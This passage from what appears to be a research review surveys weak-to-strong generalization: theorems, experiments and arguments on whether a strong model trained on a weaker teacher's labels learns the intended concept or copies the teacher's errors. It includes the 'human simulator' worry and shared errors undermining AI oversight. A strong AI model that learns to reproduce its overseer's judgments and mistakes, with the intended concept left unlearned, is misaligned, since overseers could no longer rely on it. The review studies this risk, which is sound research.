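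The team also used 154 pretraining snapshots of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each snapshot was a student that learned from a teacher model of about one billion parameters which chatbot replies people prefer. Students from the earliest snapshots did not beat their teachers, but later ones did, and the scores then levelled off. The results closely followed how well a linear probe could read the concept from the snapshot before training on any weak labels.

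This supports the first claim of the elicitation view, that weak labels work when the student already has the concept. It is weaker evidence on whether students copy their teacher's errors, because these students could train only a linear layer on a frozen network, which limits how much they can copy.

*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) studies elicitation itself. The student is a small neural network whose pretraining has narrowed the target concept to a subspace of s dimensions but has not identified the exact direction. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of training steps the student needs grows roughly as s^1.5, regardless of how many dimensions the full space has. If s is 100 and the full space has 10,000 dimensions, s^1.5 is 1,000, while the same formula applied to the full space gives a million. Under further conditions, weak-to-strong training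 also preserves the student's other concepts, whereas one standard form of fine-tuning on correct answers can damage those that resemble the target.

But the theorem sets a minimum for the student's error, which depends partly on the teacher's errors. It explains how a modest number of labels can pick out a concept the student nearly has, without showing that the student then avoids its teacher's mistakes.

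### Too few labels to copy

A student can beat its teacher even without better concepts. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear teacher and a linear student that use the same features and the same training rule, and both train until they fit their labels exactly. The study varies only the number of cases the teacher labels.

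Suppose a rule in this model has 1,000 coefficients. If the teacher labels 1,000 or more cases, the student has at least as many equations as unknowns and recovers the teacher's coefficients exactly, errors included. With 300 labels, many rules fit, and training selects the one with the smallest coefficients. This keeps a 300-dimensional part of the teacher's rule, favouring the directions in which the inputs vary most, and discards the rest. If the teacher's errors lie mainly in the other directions, the student loses more error than signal and ends up better than its teacher. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, signal and error shrink together and there is no gain. In some settings, too few labels make the student worse than its teacher because it loses too much of the signal.

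When Zeinalpour and Najafi then give the student more features than the teacher, either too few labels or the student's own limited width can filter out errors. If the number of labels and the student's width both exceed the number of input dimensions, the student again equals its teacher exactly. According to Zeinalpour and Najafi, the same pattern appears in a 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, where more teacher-labelled examples eventually drove the gain towards zero even though a large gap in capability remained.

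In the OpenAI runs, early stopping also seemed to keep the student from learning some of its teacher's errors. Medvedev and colleagues proved this in 2025 for a related model.

A student can also fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and still do better than its teacher on new cases. This is an example of *benign overfitting*. A model with far more parameters than labels can store each mistake in parameters that hardly affect its other answers. Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025) uses this effect to prove that a student can outperform its teacher at classification. Zeinalpour and Najafi point out that the proof depends on the student having better features than its teacher throughout. Still, it shows that a student can match all of its teacher's labels without learning the teacher's rule.

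### Random errors and blind spots

Some of a teacher's errors come from the particular data it learned from, and a similar teacher with different data would make different ones. Other errors come from something that no teacher of its kind can represent, so all such teachers share them. Suppose the first kind adds 0.04 to each teacher's squared error and the second adds 0.01, for a total of 0.05. If the first kind is independent across teachers, averaging ten teachers' answers reduces the squared error to 0.004 + 0.01 = 0.014, but averaging more teachers can't bring it below 0.01.

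A student with a single teacher can do some of this averaging over similar cases. But once the teacher is trained, even its accidental errors no longer change. As Lang and colleagues stress, no random process corrupts the labels, and the teacher gives the same wrong answer every time it labels the same case. A flexible enough student with enough labels can therefore learn the accidental errors too.

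Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze this question for linear models that learn step by step. The student learns some directions of the input earlier than others. It inherits the teacher's accidental errors in full in the directions it has already learned, but only a small fraction of them in the rest. If both models can represent the task and the task involves only a few directions, the student beats its teacher whenever the number of labels is above some threshold. The gain is largest at an intermediate number of labels, before the student has learned many directions that contain only noise.

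More labels don't help the student learn to use a feature that its teacher can't represent. In the earlier example, the student with separate features a and b could have learned the correct rule, but its teacher can't represent b. The labels therefore contain no information about b, and the student gives it no weight, however many labels it gets. Wu and colleagues prove that, in general, the student's lasting disadvantage relative to a student trained on correct labels depends on the part of the correct rule that the student can represent and the teacher can't.

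A blind spot that causes little error in training can cause much more in new situations. If the standard deviation of b were three times as large there, the student's error would rise from 0.09 to 0.81. The teacher that checks only for listed dangerous functions has this kind of blind spot.

### Errors that both models share

The student may also have made some of the same mistakes as its teacher without copying them, since the two models may have learned from similar text. Many proposed methods also let the student's own knowledge correct the teacher's labels. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of cases, and the student would be wrong on 10% if it relied on its own knowledge.

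| How the errors overlap | Both wrong | Teacher wrong, student right | Models disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 2% | 18% | 26% |
| All of the student's errors are also the teacher's | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The student's knowledge could correct nine tenths of the teacher's mistakes if the two models' errors are independent, but only half if they overlap completely. With complete overlap, the models would also disagree much less often, so a low rate of disagreement can come from shared mistakes as well as from good labels. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Goel, Strüber and colleagues, raises this concern.

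Shared errors also complicate the evidence for mimicry. When a trained student repeats its teacher's mistake, it may have copied the mistake or acquired it in pretraining, and cleaner labels would prevent only the copying. The theorems above mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the student could learn the correct rule, or come close to it, from correct labels.

### Demski's limit argument

In the post *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, Abram Demski (2025) argues that mimicry must eventually return. The hypotheses that a strong enough student can consider will include one that reproduces its teacher. Like the human simulator, this hypothesis predicts the wrong labels as well as the right ones, so with enough labels the student will adopt it.

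A student may have to be much stronger than its teacher to copy the teacher's errors. Demski's example is a weak model that is undecided between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails". It gives each toss a 50% chance of heads, so labels sampled from it one at a time look like the tosses of a fair coin. A student with both of the weak model's hypotheses may lack the hypothesis of a fair coin, and then it can't imitate the labels. To imitate them, it must represent the teacher as a whole, including the teacher's uncertainty. Demski compares this with emulators for old video games, which need far more powerful hardware than the original consoles did. One reader objected that such a teacher would produce all heads or all tails. Demski calls sampling each toss separately a drastic simplification.

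None of the theorems contradicts the argument if the student can represent its teacher's rule and training finds the best fit to unlimited labels. Two of them prove versions of it. Yao, Yang and colleagues show that the student's gain over its teacher disappears when the two no longer disagree, and Zeinalpour and Najafi show that their student becomes an exact copy. The other theorems narrow the argument by showing that plentiful labels alone aren't enough to make a student copy its teacher.

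| Result | What prevents copying | With unlimited labels | Mimicry returns when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charikar and colleagues | The student can't represent the teacher's rule | Gain remains | The student can represent it |
| Lang and colleagues | The student treats neighbours alike | Gain can remain | The student can separate mistakes from their neighbours |
| Zeinalpour and Najafi | Few labels, or a narrow student | Gain can remain only if the student is narrow | Labels and width both exceed the input dimensions |
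| Wu and colleagues | The student has not yet learned the noisy directions | Gain shrinks towards zero if training continues in full | The student has learned those directions |

The theorem by Wu and colleagues comes closest to a contradiction, because their student can represent its teacher exactly and still outperforms it at every number of labels above the threshold. But the best possible fit to the labels is the teacher's own rule, so the gain must shrink as training approaches that fit. The gain could therefore become too small to matter, even though it never stops at any finite number of labels.

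Most of the obstacles in the table are limits on the student, and a stronger student has fewer of them, so relying on these gains with much stronger models is risky. But the theorems don't establish how close today's students are to the limit, and developers still control the number of labels and the length of training.

### Soft updates with a fixed budget

Demski's proposal uses that control. In ordinary Bayesian learning, a learner treats each observation as certain and discards every hypothesis that contradicts it. A soft update only shifts the odds. For instance, it might double the odds of a hypothesis from 2:1 to 4:1, which raises its probability from 67% to 80%. If every label shifts the odds by the same amount, the student still learns to mimic the teacher, only more slowly. Demski therefore requires the total influence of the teacher's labels to stay below a fixed bound, so later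 labels must count for less and less.

Suppose each label of weight w multiplies the odds of every rule that matches it by 2ʷ, and the weights add up to 40 however many labels there are. The intended concept matches 95% of the labels, the teacher's rule matches all of them, and an unrelated distinction matches half. Training then multiplies the odds of the concept over the unrelated distinction by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000, because (0.95 − 0.5) × 40 = 18. It multiplies the odds of the teacher's rule over the concept by only 2², or 4, because (1 − 0.95) × 40 = 2. If pretraining has made the concept more than four times as probable as the teacher's rule, the student keeps the concept. Without the limit on total weight, 10,000 labels of weight 1 would multiply the odds of the teacher's rule over the concept by 2⁵⁰⁰.

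The bound on a label's influence must be high enough for the labels to identify the concept, but low enough that they don't identify the teacher's rule instead. Setting it well requires some idea of how often the teacher is wrong and how strongly pretraining favours the concept. If pretraining favours the teacher's rule, as it might with a human teacher, no bound will help. Demski says he wrote the post in a hurry and has not defined how to measure a label's influence.

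The analysis by Wu and colleagues has a similar result. The directions their student learns depend on the number of labels multiplied by the size of the training steps. Developers can therefore keep the set of learned directions fixed by shrinking the steps as they add labels. The student then becomes more precise in those directions without picking up most of the teacher's noise in other directions.

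Demski concedes that soft updates offer no more hope than before of generalizing across distribution shifts or exceeding human performance. The example shows that they can't help with student-side shift because two rules that match the same labels gain the same number of doublings, whatever the bound. The odds between the two rules therefore stay the same as they were after pretraining. If a rule agrees with the intended concept on every case the teacher labelled but differs from it later, only the student's existing concepts can make that rule less likely than the intended one.

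## Do stronger models share weaker models' concepts?

Several rules can fit a teacher's labels equally well. If the student's existing concepts determine which rule it learns, the labels are more likely to keep their meaning when those concepts are similar to the teacher's. Yudkowsky expects little overlap for concepts that depend on the thinker, while John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the world itself leads different minds to the same concepts.

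### The natural abstraction hypothesis

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth divides this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, into three claims. The first is that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same abstractions, which are summaries that leave out most of the detail. The second is that people mostly use these abstractions. The third is that these abstractions mostly consist of information that matters at a distance.

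A water bottle contains an enormous number of particles, but six numbers describe its position and orientation, and a few more describe the lid. Noise wipes out nearly all other information about the particles before it can affect anything across the room. Wentworth's "telephone theorem" makes this precise for worlds like ours, where things directly affect only what is near them: the only information still relevant very far away is information that passes along the way almost perfectly intact. Any system that predicts or influences distant things has to work with that information, whatever the system is made of.

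He also points to how children learn words. Babies need only one or two examples to learn what an apple is, so they must already have a short list of candidate concepts, and the adults who teach them must have nearly the same list. But babies and adults have similar brains, so the example doesn't show that a very different learner would have the same list.

Wentworth concedes that good performance doesn't guarantee familiar concepts. A system could encrypt its inputs, compute with what looks like noise, and decrypt the result. He expects training to favour natural abstractions because training tends to find solutions that still work when the data or the model's parameters change a little. At the time of the interview, his mathematics did not yet cover which kinds of agent would converge on these abstractions.

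The emphasis on distance raises another problem, which is that a strong model's concept of a diamond might cover anything with the right shine, hardness and density, whatever it is made of. One answer is that distant things can also share their inner structure. Trees of one species have nearly the same DNA in different forests because they inherited it from common ancestors, so a sample from one tree gives information about the others. Diamonds everywhere also share the same arrangement of carbon atoms, and a concept of diamond could include it.

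### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when one agent's concept must be available to another agent. They represent a concept as a *latent variable*, a quantity that a model infers rather than observes, such as the temperature of a gas. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world that both agents can observe. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

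P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

The first condition means that once we know Λ, we can learn nothing more about one part from the other. The second means that we can work out Λ from either part alone. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. Once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules at one end of the container from those at the other, and a thermometer gives nearly the same reading at either end.

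For an exact example, suppose two log files from one computer both begin with its serial number, and the rest of each file is unrelated random text. The serial number is a natural latent, and Alice uses it as her concept. Bob's concept is the entire text of the first file, which also accounts for everything the files have in common. Anyone who knows Bob's text can read Alice's serial number from it.

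Wentworth and Lorell prove that this works for any concept Bob might have, as long as he and Alice make the same predictions about the two files and his concept accounts for every connection between the files. The files share the serial number, so his concept has to contain it.

They also prove that only natural latents have this guarantee. Suppose Alice's concept were the serial number together with the next word in the first file. The second file doesn't reveal that word, so the concept fails the second condition. If Bob's concept were the entire text of the second file, Alice's concept would have no counterpart in it.

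### What the guarantee leaves open

If "safe" is a natural latent, a strong student's internal state determines whether code is safe in its weak teacher's sense. But "safe" probably doesn't meet the conditions for a natural latent. A single flawed line can make a long program unsafe without leaving any trace in the other lines, so we can't always tell from one part of a program whether the whole is safe.

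We could choose other parts of the world, such as two reviewers' reports. But if both reviewers always miss the same kind of flaw, their reports share a verdict that includes those mistakes, so the natural latent is closer to the teacher's rule than to the intended concept.

The theorem also requires the two agents to make the same predictions about the parts in question, but a stronger student will often predict better than its teacher. For instance, a predictor that can tell jadeite from nephrite will predict different densities for two stones that the owner in 1763 would have called by the same name. The theorem's guarantee doesn't cover observations that reveal such differences.

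Even when the student's state determines the concept, the translation may be long. Bob's concept of a gas could be the exact state of every molecule in half the container. That state determines the temperature, but Bob doesn't have to use temperature in his reasoning. Wentworth's imagined AI, which models the world only as quantum fields, could meet the theorem's conditions in the same way, and its developers would still have to work out which parts of its model correspond to people. So the theorem doesn't settle whether, as Christiano and colleagues feared, translation becomes harder than simulating the teacher.

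Wentworth and Lorell have a partial answer. They expect systems with limited room for information to represent a natural latent explicitly, because it is the smallest summary that accounts for the connection between the parts. This is plausible for temperature, but their proof does not show that real systems do this.

Real concepts will usually meet the conditions only approximately, and one of the paper's examples shows where the approximation fails. Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips came up heads, and does the same with another 1,000 flips. "Mostly heads" is approximately a natural latent. After seeing one batch, she has on average only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's majority (1 bit is complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question). The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

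Most of that uncertainty comes from coins whose chance of heads is within about three percentage points of 50%. For a perfectly fair coin, the majority in one batch doesn't help predict the majority in the next. A translation can therefore work very well on average but be useless for cases near the boundary of the concept.

### Do models arrange the same things in the same way?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed a similar idea about existing neural networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learned from different kinds of data.

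To compare models, researchers give a vision model 1,024 images from Wikipedia and a language model the matching captions. Each model turns an input into a long list of numbers, its representation. For the main measure, researchers find the ten inputs in each model whose representations are nearest to that of a given input, and count how many of the ten are the same. If an image of a lighthouse and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.3. The models' score is the average over all pairs, and unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. More capable language models score higher.

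Some of the other evidence for convergence did not hold up. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that measures of overall similarity tend to give larger networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Larger networks usually represent each input as a longer list of numbers, and longer lists produce more similarity by chance. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score by luck.

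Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects in 204 pairs of vision and language models. They randomly re-paired the images and captions many times and counted only similarity above what the random pairings produced. After the correction, the correlation between the language model's capability and linear CKA, a popular measure of overall similarity, fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between capability and the overlap between neighbours stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart those things are.

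*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers computed each model's minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links that joins all 1,024 inputs with the smallest total length. More capable models generally had more of these links in common. But when the researchers also required the distances to match, the agreement shrank quickly.

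| A shared link counts half if the two distances differ by | Share of neighbour score left | Share of spanning-tree score left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A factor of 2 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| About 7% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| About 0.7% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some decline is inevitable, since a stricter test lowers every imperfect score. You et al. therefore give more weight to how much agreement grows with model size. This growth also weakened as the test became stricter about distances. That matters for the original hypothesis because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) points out, the hypothesis's idealized theory implies that distances should also agree, although its main measure ignores them.

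These results support a modest version of the convergence claim, in which capable models increasingly agree about which everyday things are alike. They don't compare a weak model with a strong one of the same kind, but two such models should agree more than a vision model and a language model do.

### Moving a concept from a small model to a large one

Dong, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *CONTRANS*, tested directly whether a larger language model can use a smaller one's concept. They gave the small model pairs of contrasting texts, such as the same question with an instruction to be honest and with an instruction to be dishonest. The concept vector is the average difference between the model's activations on the two kinds of text:

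v = average of (h₊ − h₋)

The larger model has different activations, often with more dimensions, so the vector needs translating. The researchers ran ordinary text through both models and found the linear map F that best predicts the large model's activations from the small one's. They then added the translated vector to the large model's activations while it worked:

new h = h + α F(v)

where α sets the strength of the push. The large model's parameters stayed the same.

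They took an honesty vector from a chat model with seven billion parameters (7B) and added it to larger base models, which had not yet had any training in how to behave as assistants. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of 817 misleading questions. The results for the LLaMA 2 family were:

| | 13B model | 70B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model alone | 17.9% | 22.1% |
| With the 7B chat model's honesty vector | 36.5% | 33.9% |
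| With the vector from a chat model of its own size | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| Chat model of the same size | 36.8% | 30.2% |

Both larger models did better than the 7B chat model that the vector came from, which scored only 31.2%. The vector also worked at least as well as one from a chat model of the larger size. This is good evidence that the two sizes represent something about honesty in closely related ways.

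The match was weaker for toxicity. A fairness vector reduced the share of toxic replies from 91.8% to 34.1% in the 13B model, but the 13B chat model's share was only 0.1%. Applying the vector more strongly could reduce the share to zero, but the replies often became incoherent.

Dong and colleagues also found limits to this sharing when they moved emotion vectors between Pythia models, which were all trained on the same text and ranged from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Transfers to or from the two smallest models, with 14 million and 70 million parameters, gave no benefit. Clear differences between emotions appeared only in models with 410 million parameters or more. A very weak teacher may therefore lack the concept that its labels are supposed to identify.

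Transfer also depended on how closely related the models were. The original LLaMA-7B scored 17.6% on TruthfulQA. Honesty vectors from three chat models built on its close relative, LLaMA 2, raised this to between 25.1% and 30.2%. A vector from Mistral-7B raised it only to 21.4%, though Mistral itself scored higher on the test than two of those three models. The researchers attribute the difference to architecture and the amount of pretraining data.

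### Ordinary cases and the edge of a concept

Two models can agree about ordinary inputs but disagree about where a concept's boundary lies. Suppose 10 of the 1,024 inputs in a neighbour test are very unusual, and the models disagree completely about what those ten resemble. Those inputs would score zero, but this would lower the average by less than 0.01. The ten might be the kind of program a strong model will meet in new situations.

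Distances also affect where a concept's boundary falls. Suppose training places the boundary of "safe" halfway between a program that the teacher called safe and one that it called unsafe. Both models put the safe program at 0 on a line and the unsafe one at 10. One model puts a new program at 2 and classifies it as safe, while the other puts it at 8 and classifies it as unsafe. In both models, the spanning tree links the new program to each of the other two, so comparing only the links would show perfect agreement.

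*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related philosophical objection, that similarity alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If an internal state occurs when a system sees a horse, and also when it sees a cow in poor light, the state might represent "horse" with occasional mistakes, or "horse or badly lit cow" with none. Two models that share the state would look equally similar under either reading. For the same reason, similarity alone doesn't show whether a student has the intended concept or the teacher's rule.

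Concept transfer doesn't resolve the ambiguity either, because a vector gives a direction, such as "more honest", but not the point where honesty ends. In an early test, Dong and colleagues took a vector for fear from LLaMA-7B and added it to LLaMA-13B while the larger model read about scenes that involved other emotions. They counted the transfer as a success when the larger model called these scenes fearful. The test therefore showed that the vector could control the larger model's answers, but not that the two models agreed about which scenes are frightening.

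The honesty vector in the main test also came from the TruthfulQA questions, without their answers. The researchers separately tried extracting the vector from different examples. That checks whether the vector depends on those questions, but not whether two models classify unusual cases alike.

An experiment on image classifiers comes closer to the question because it measured performance on unusual inputs. Pogoncheff and Beyeler's *BIRD* trained student models to match the internal structure of a teacher's representations. This made the students more robust to images unlike their training data, with accuracy up to 18% higher than the next best method. It worked even when the student had 25 times as many parameters as the teacher and the teacher had learned from much simpler images. Across more than 400 teacher-student pairs, three properties of the teacher's representations explained up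 to 85% of the variation in how well the transfer worked.

So a small model's representations can help a larger model in unfamiliar situations. But the students had to be trained to match those representations, so their success doesn't show that the models would have shared them without that training. Accuracy against known answers also doesn't show whether a student classifies cases the same way as its teacher, since a student can gain accuracy by avoiding its teacher's mistakes.

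The transfer experiments, like the OpenAI probes, suggest that a model can have a concept without fully using it. The LLaMA 2 13B base model answered 17.9% of the misleading questions correctly, and adding one vector roughly doubled that score without any training. A vector from the 7B base model, which also had no chat training, raised the score only to 25.1%. Dong and colleagues conclude that base models learn the concept of honesty in pretraining, and that later training makes them express it more strongly.

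### Shared data or a shared world?

Models might also agree because they learned from similar material. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and they chose subjects that interest people. Most networks also tend toward simple, smooth solutions. A model trained only on simulations of quantum systems or folding proteins might group things in ways that match no human concept. If this explanation is right, convergence reflects current training methods and doesn't show that every capable mind would end up with our concepts.

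Defenders of natural abstractions can reply that some summaries are good because of how the world works. A gas's temperature helps predict its behaviour because collisions quickly erase almost everything else about its molecules, regardless of who is observing. But temperature is a poor summary for an observer who follows individual molecules over a billionth of a second. Two systems may therefore need to make predictions at similar scales before the way the world works leads them to the same concepts.

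A weak teacher and a strong student may share enough concepts for weak-to-strong training just because they learned from similar human text, even if not every possible mind would converge on those concepts. The weaker transfer from Mistral fits this explanation, although Mistral's different architecture could also account for it. The overlap could shrink if strong models learn more from their own trial and error, or from data that no human or weak model has interpreted, because their new concepts would then come from experience their teachers lack.

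The Platonic hypothesis predicts that models' concepts will agree more as models improve. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth describes the opposite prediction, that AI concepts become more alien as systems become more powerful. So far, agreement about neighbours has grown with capability, but the language models in those comparisons date from 2023 or earlier. Concepts could also converge while models are catching up with human knowledge and diverge once they go beyond it, and comparisons based on Wikipedia captions would probably miss that change.

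## What students of weak teachers do in unfamiliar situations

Measures of shared concepts mostly cover everyday inputs, but the three views disagree about how a student will handle unusual ones.

Most of the relevant experiments cover only part of this question. In some, a weak teacher labels unfamiliar cases, but the researchers test the student on more cases of the same kind. In others, the researchers test the student on a new kind of case, but they trained it on correct labels instead of a weak teacher's.

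### A teacher that labels damaged pictures

Jeon and colleagues used AlexNet as the teacher, as the OpenAI team had done. AlexNet had trained on ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories. It then labelled pictures from ImageNet-C, which covers 19 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and random noise. The student, DINO ResNet50, trained on these labels and was tested on classifying other pictures with the same kind of damage, so the shift affected only the teacher.

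Students did worse than their teachers on 11 of the 19 kinds of damage, but that count averages two versions of the experiment. With a ready-made AlexNet, the number was 6. When the researchers retrained AlexNet's last layer from different random starting points, it was 14. The losses were always smaller than two percentage points, so the more important result is how little the students gained. These are some of the figures for the ready-made AlexNet:

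| Damage | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy with correct labels | PGR with the teacher's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56% | 64% | 0.74 |
| Brightness | 43% | 59% | 0.40 |
| JPEG compression | 38% | 53% | 0.10 |
| Fog | 14% | 47% | 0.02 |
| Gaussian noise | 5% | 40% | −0.01 |
| Glass blur | 11% | 31% | −0.09 |

Students closed between 10% and 44% of the gap on the four kinds of damage where the teacher was right more than 37% of the time. They never closed more than 6% on the other fifteen, where the teacher was right less than 30% of the time.

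With Gaussian noise, the student stayed at about 5% accuracy, though it could have reached 40% with correct labels. Labels that are right 5% of the time can still be informative, because a random guess among 1,000 categories is right only 0.1% of the time. But they help only if the wrong answers are scattered. Noise may make a network repeat the same few wrong answers, and a student can learn those.

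This is consistent with students mimicking their teachers, but it doesn't prove that they did. Jeon and colleagues report how often students were right, but not how often they made the same mistakes as their teachers.

### New cameras, hospitals and exams

The researchers also tested shifts that occur in practice. For images, AlexNet taught a larger network, DINO ViT-B/8, in which only the final linear layer was trainable. For text, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 7 billion or 70 billion. In each case, the teacher was trained on data from one setting and then labelled data from another.

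| Data the teacher had to label | Teacher | Student of one teacher | Student with RAVEN | Student with correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 43.8% | 46.8% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 66.9% | 67.8% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2% | 25.7% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Product reviews by new reviewers (0.5B to 7B) | 66.3% | 67.7% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
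| US medical exam, after training on an Indian one (0.5B to 70B) | 25.7% | 27.6% | 27.7% | 36.4% |

In the wildlife photographs, the student's features were good enough to identify the animals almost perfectly, but after training on its teacher's labels, it reached only 46.8%. A student can be capable of applying a concept and still not learn from poor labels which concept to apply. This limits the elicitation view, which depends on labels good enough to pick out the right concept.

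The auxiliary confidence loss had worked well on OpenAI's language tasks, but it raised average accuracy on the three image tasks only from 46.8% to 47.2%. One likely reason is that the student's final layer started from random values. The student had no answers of its own at first, so the confidence loss could only strengthen what the teacher's labels had already taught it.

### Choosing among several teachers

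RAVEN, the method in the third column of figures, gives the student several teachers and learns during training how much weight to give each one. The teachers usually differ only in their random starting points. Their accuracies stay within about two points of the average on familiar data but vary much more on unfamiliar data, so it matters which one the student follows.

The student first trains only on cases where all the teachers agree, and each teacher has equal weight. Then it trains on every case while the weights change too. With three teachers, the loss is

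loss = CE(θ₁t₁ + θ₂t₂ + θ₃t₃, s)

where t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the teachers' answers, s is the student's, and the weights θ add up to 1. Because the loss is linear in its target, it equals

θ₁ CE(t₁, s) + θ₂ CE(t₂, s) + θ₃ CE(t₃, s)

so moving weight to the teacher that the student agrees with most lowers the loss. Suppose the student typically gives 80% probability to the first teacher's answers and 50% to the second's. Their terms are then about 0.22 and 0.69, and training shifts weight from the second teacher to the first.

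The formula contains no information about which teacher is right. An untrained student could give the most weight to whichever teacher happened to match its initial predictions, so RAVEN starts with the cases on which all teachers agree. Jeon and colleagues assume that the teachers' average resembles the best teacher, so a student that has learned the average will agree most with the best one. In most of their runs, the most accurate teacher got the highest weight. On the image tasks, RAVEN's average accuracy was 52.0%, compared with 51.7% for students that learned only from the best teacher, which the researchers had identified using correct labels.

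RAVEN raised average accuracy on image classification by only about two points over the best comparable method, from 49.8% to 52.0%. That method weights the teachers equally throughout. The paper's headline figure of a 55% improvement refers to PGR, which rose from 0.10 to 0.16. Students with a single teacher scored 46.8%, so more than half of RAVEN's total gain came from using three teachers instead of one.

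RAVEN also can't correct a mistake that all the teachers share. If every teacher approves programs that call no listed dangerous function, the student starts training on those mistakes. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that teachers with different random starts may not be as varied as human experts. They also tried teachers trained on data from different groups of cameras, hospitals or periods. On the wildlife photographs, students of one such teacher were 48.4% accurate, compared with the teachers' average of 53.8%. This loss was much larger than on any of the damaged pictures. RAVEN raised accuracy to 56.0%.

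In one experiment that resembles alignment training, teachers learned from human comparisons of which reply was more helpful, then judged which of two replies was more *harmless*. The researchers trained the student on those judgments and had GPT-4o compare its replies from before and after this training. GPT-4o preferred the newer replies 61.4% of the time with one teacher, 64.0% with RAVEN and 67.0% with correct labels. Students whose teachers had learned about harmlessness directly scored almost the same, 61.5% with one teacher and 63.6% with RAVEN. But the students of the helpfulness teachers had three times as many training examples, which may have hidden a loss from the shift from helpfulness to harmlessness.

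### Larger students under the same shift

If students become more likely to simulate their teachers as the difference in ability grows, larger students should recover a smaller share of the performance gap (PGR). Jeon and colleagues varied the student's size and found little sign of this. On the product reviews, a 0.5B teacher was right 66.3% of the time. Its 7B student reached 67.7%, a PGR of 0.30, and its 14B student reached 71.0%, a PGR of 0.50. On the American medical exam, PGR was about 0.18 for both a 7B and a 70B student.

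Larger students also had a higher average PGR across the classification tasks. With GPT-2 as the teacher, Qwen students had a PGR of 0.11 at 0.5B parameters and 0.30 at 7B, while Llama students had 0.03 at 1B and 0.17 at 8B. In the comparisons between image models, the larger student did as well as the smaller one or better.

These results count against the idea that mimicry already grows with every increase in the student's size. They are weaker evidence against the original argument, in which translation becomes harder than simulation only at some unknown size. The training and test data were also of the same kind, so a rule that worked only on that kind of data would have scored just as well.

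### From easy questions to hard ones

A developer could avoid teacher-side shift by having the teacher label only the cases it understands, then hope the student extends the concept to harder ones. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can extend what they learn from easy questions to harder ones, but it used correct answers to the easy questions instead of a weak teacher's labels.

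The main student was Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters. It learned either from about ten worked examples in its prompt or from fine-tuning on 160 questions. In one test, it learned from high-school science questions and had to answer college ones. In another, it learned from arithmetic problems with two or three steps and had to solve problems with six to eleven.

Hase and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of hard training questions the easy ones provided:

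share recovered = (easy − none) / (hard − none)

Each term is accuracy on hard test questions after training on easy questions, hard questions, or none. If a model is right 50% of the time with no training, 60% after training on hard questions and 58% after training on easy ones, the share is 80%. The formula resembles PGR but uses the untrained strong model as its baseline instead of a weak teacher. Hase and colleagues prefer this baseline because an untrained strong model often beats a trained weak one, so a student could have a high PGR without learning anything from the labels.

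The share was usually between 70% and 100%. For the step from high school to college, it was close to 100% for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It was lower for larger steps, with 74% on college questions after training on eighth-grade questions and 57% after training on third-grade ones.

This is among the best evidence for the elicitation view under student-side shift. Correct answers to third-grade questions also fit the rule "answer as a bright eight-year-old would", but the model evidently learned something better. Ten examples can't teach college physics, so the knowledge must have come from pretraining. OpenAI got a much worse result on the hardest chess puzzles, where training on easy puzzles didn't help. Perhaps a model can recall a physics fact it has read but can't find a chess move it lacks the skill to calculate.

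However, this test can't distinguish a model that has learned to give the correct answer from one that has learned to predict what an expert would say, because experts can answer all of these college questions. The two models would differ only on questions that experts get wrong. The test questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data, which Hase and colleagues could not check.

The researchers also found that when 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard ones had wrong answers, training on the easy questions gave better results on hard college questions. This is a good reason to have a teacher label what it knows best. However, the researchers varied only how many labels were wrong. A weak teacher's errors usually follow a pattern, which may matter more than their number.

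### Reward models far from their training data

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) also tested models in unfamiliar situations without a weak teacher, and their results are less encouraging. They trained models to choose which of two replies follows an instruction better, using at most 650 examples whose labels were treated as correct. They then tested the models on 69 shifts to other kinds of instruction. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

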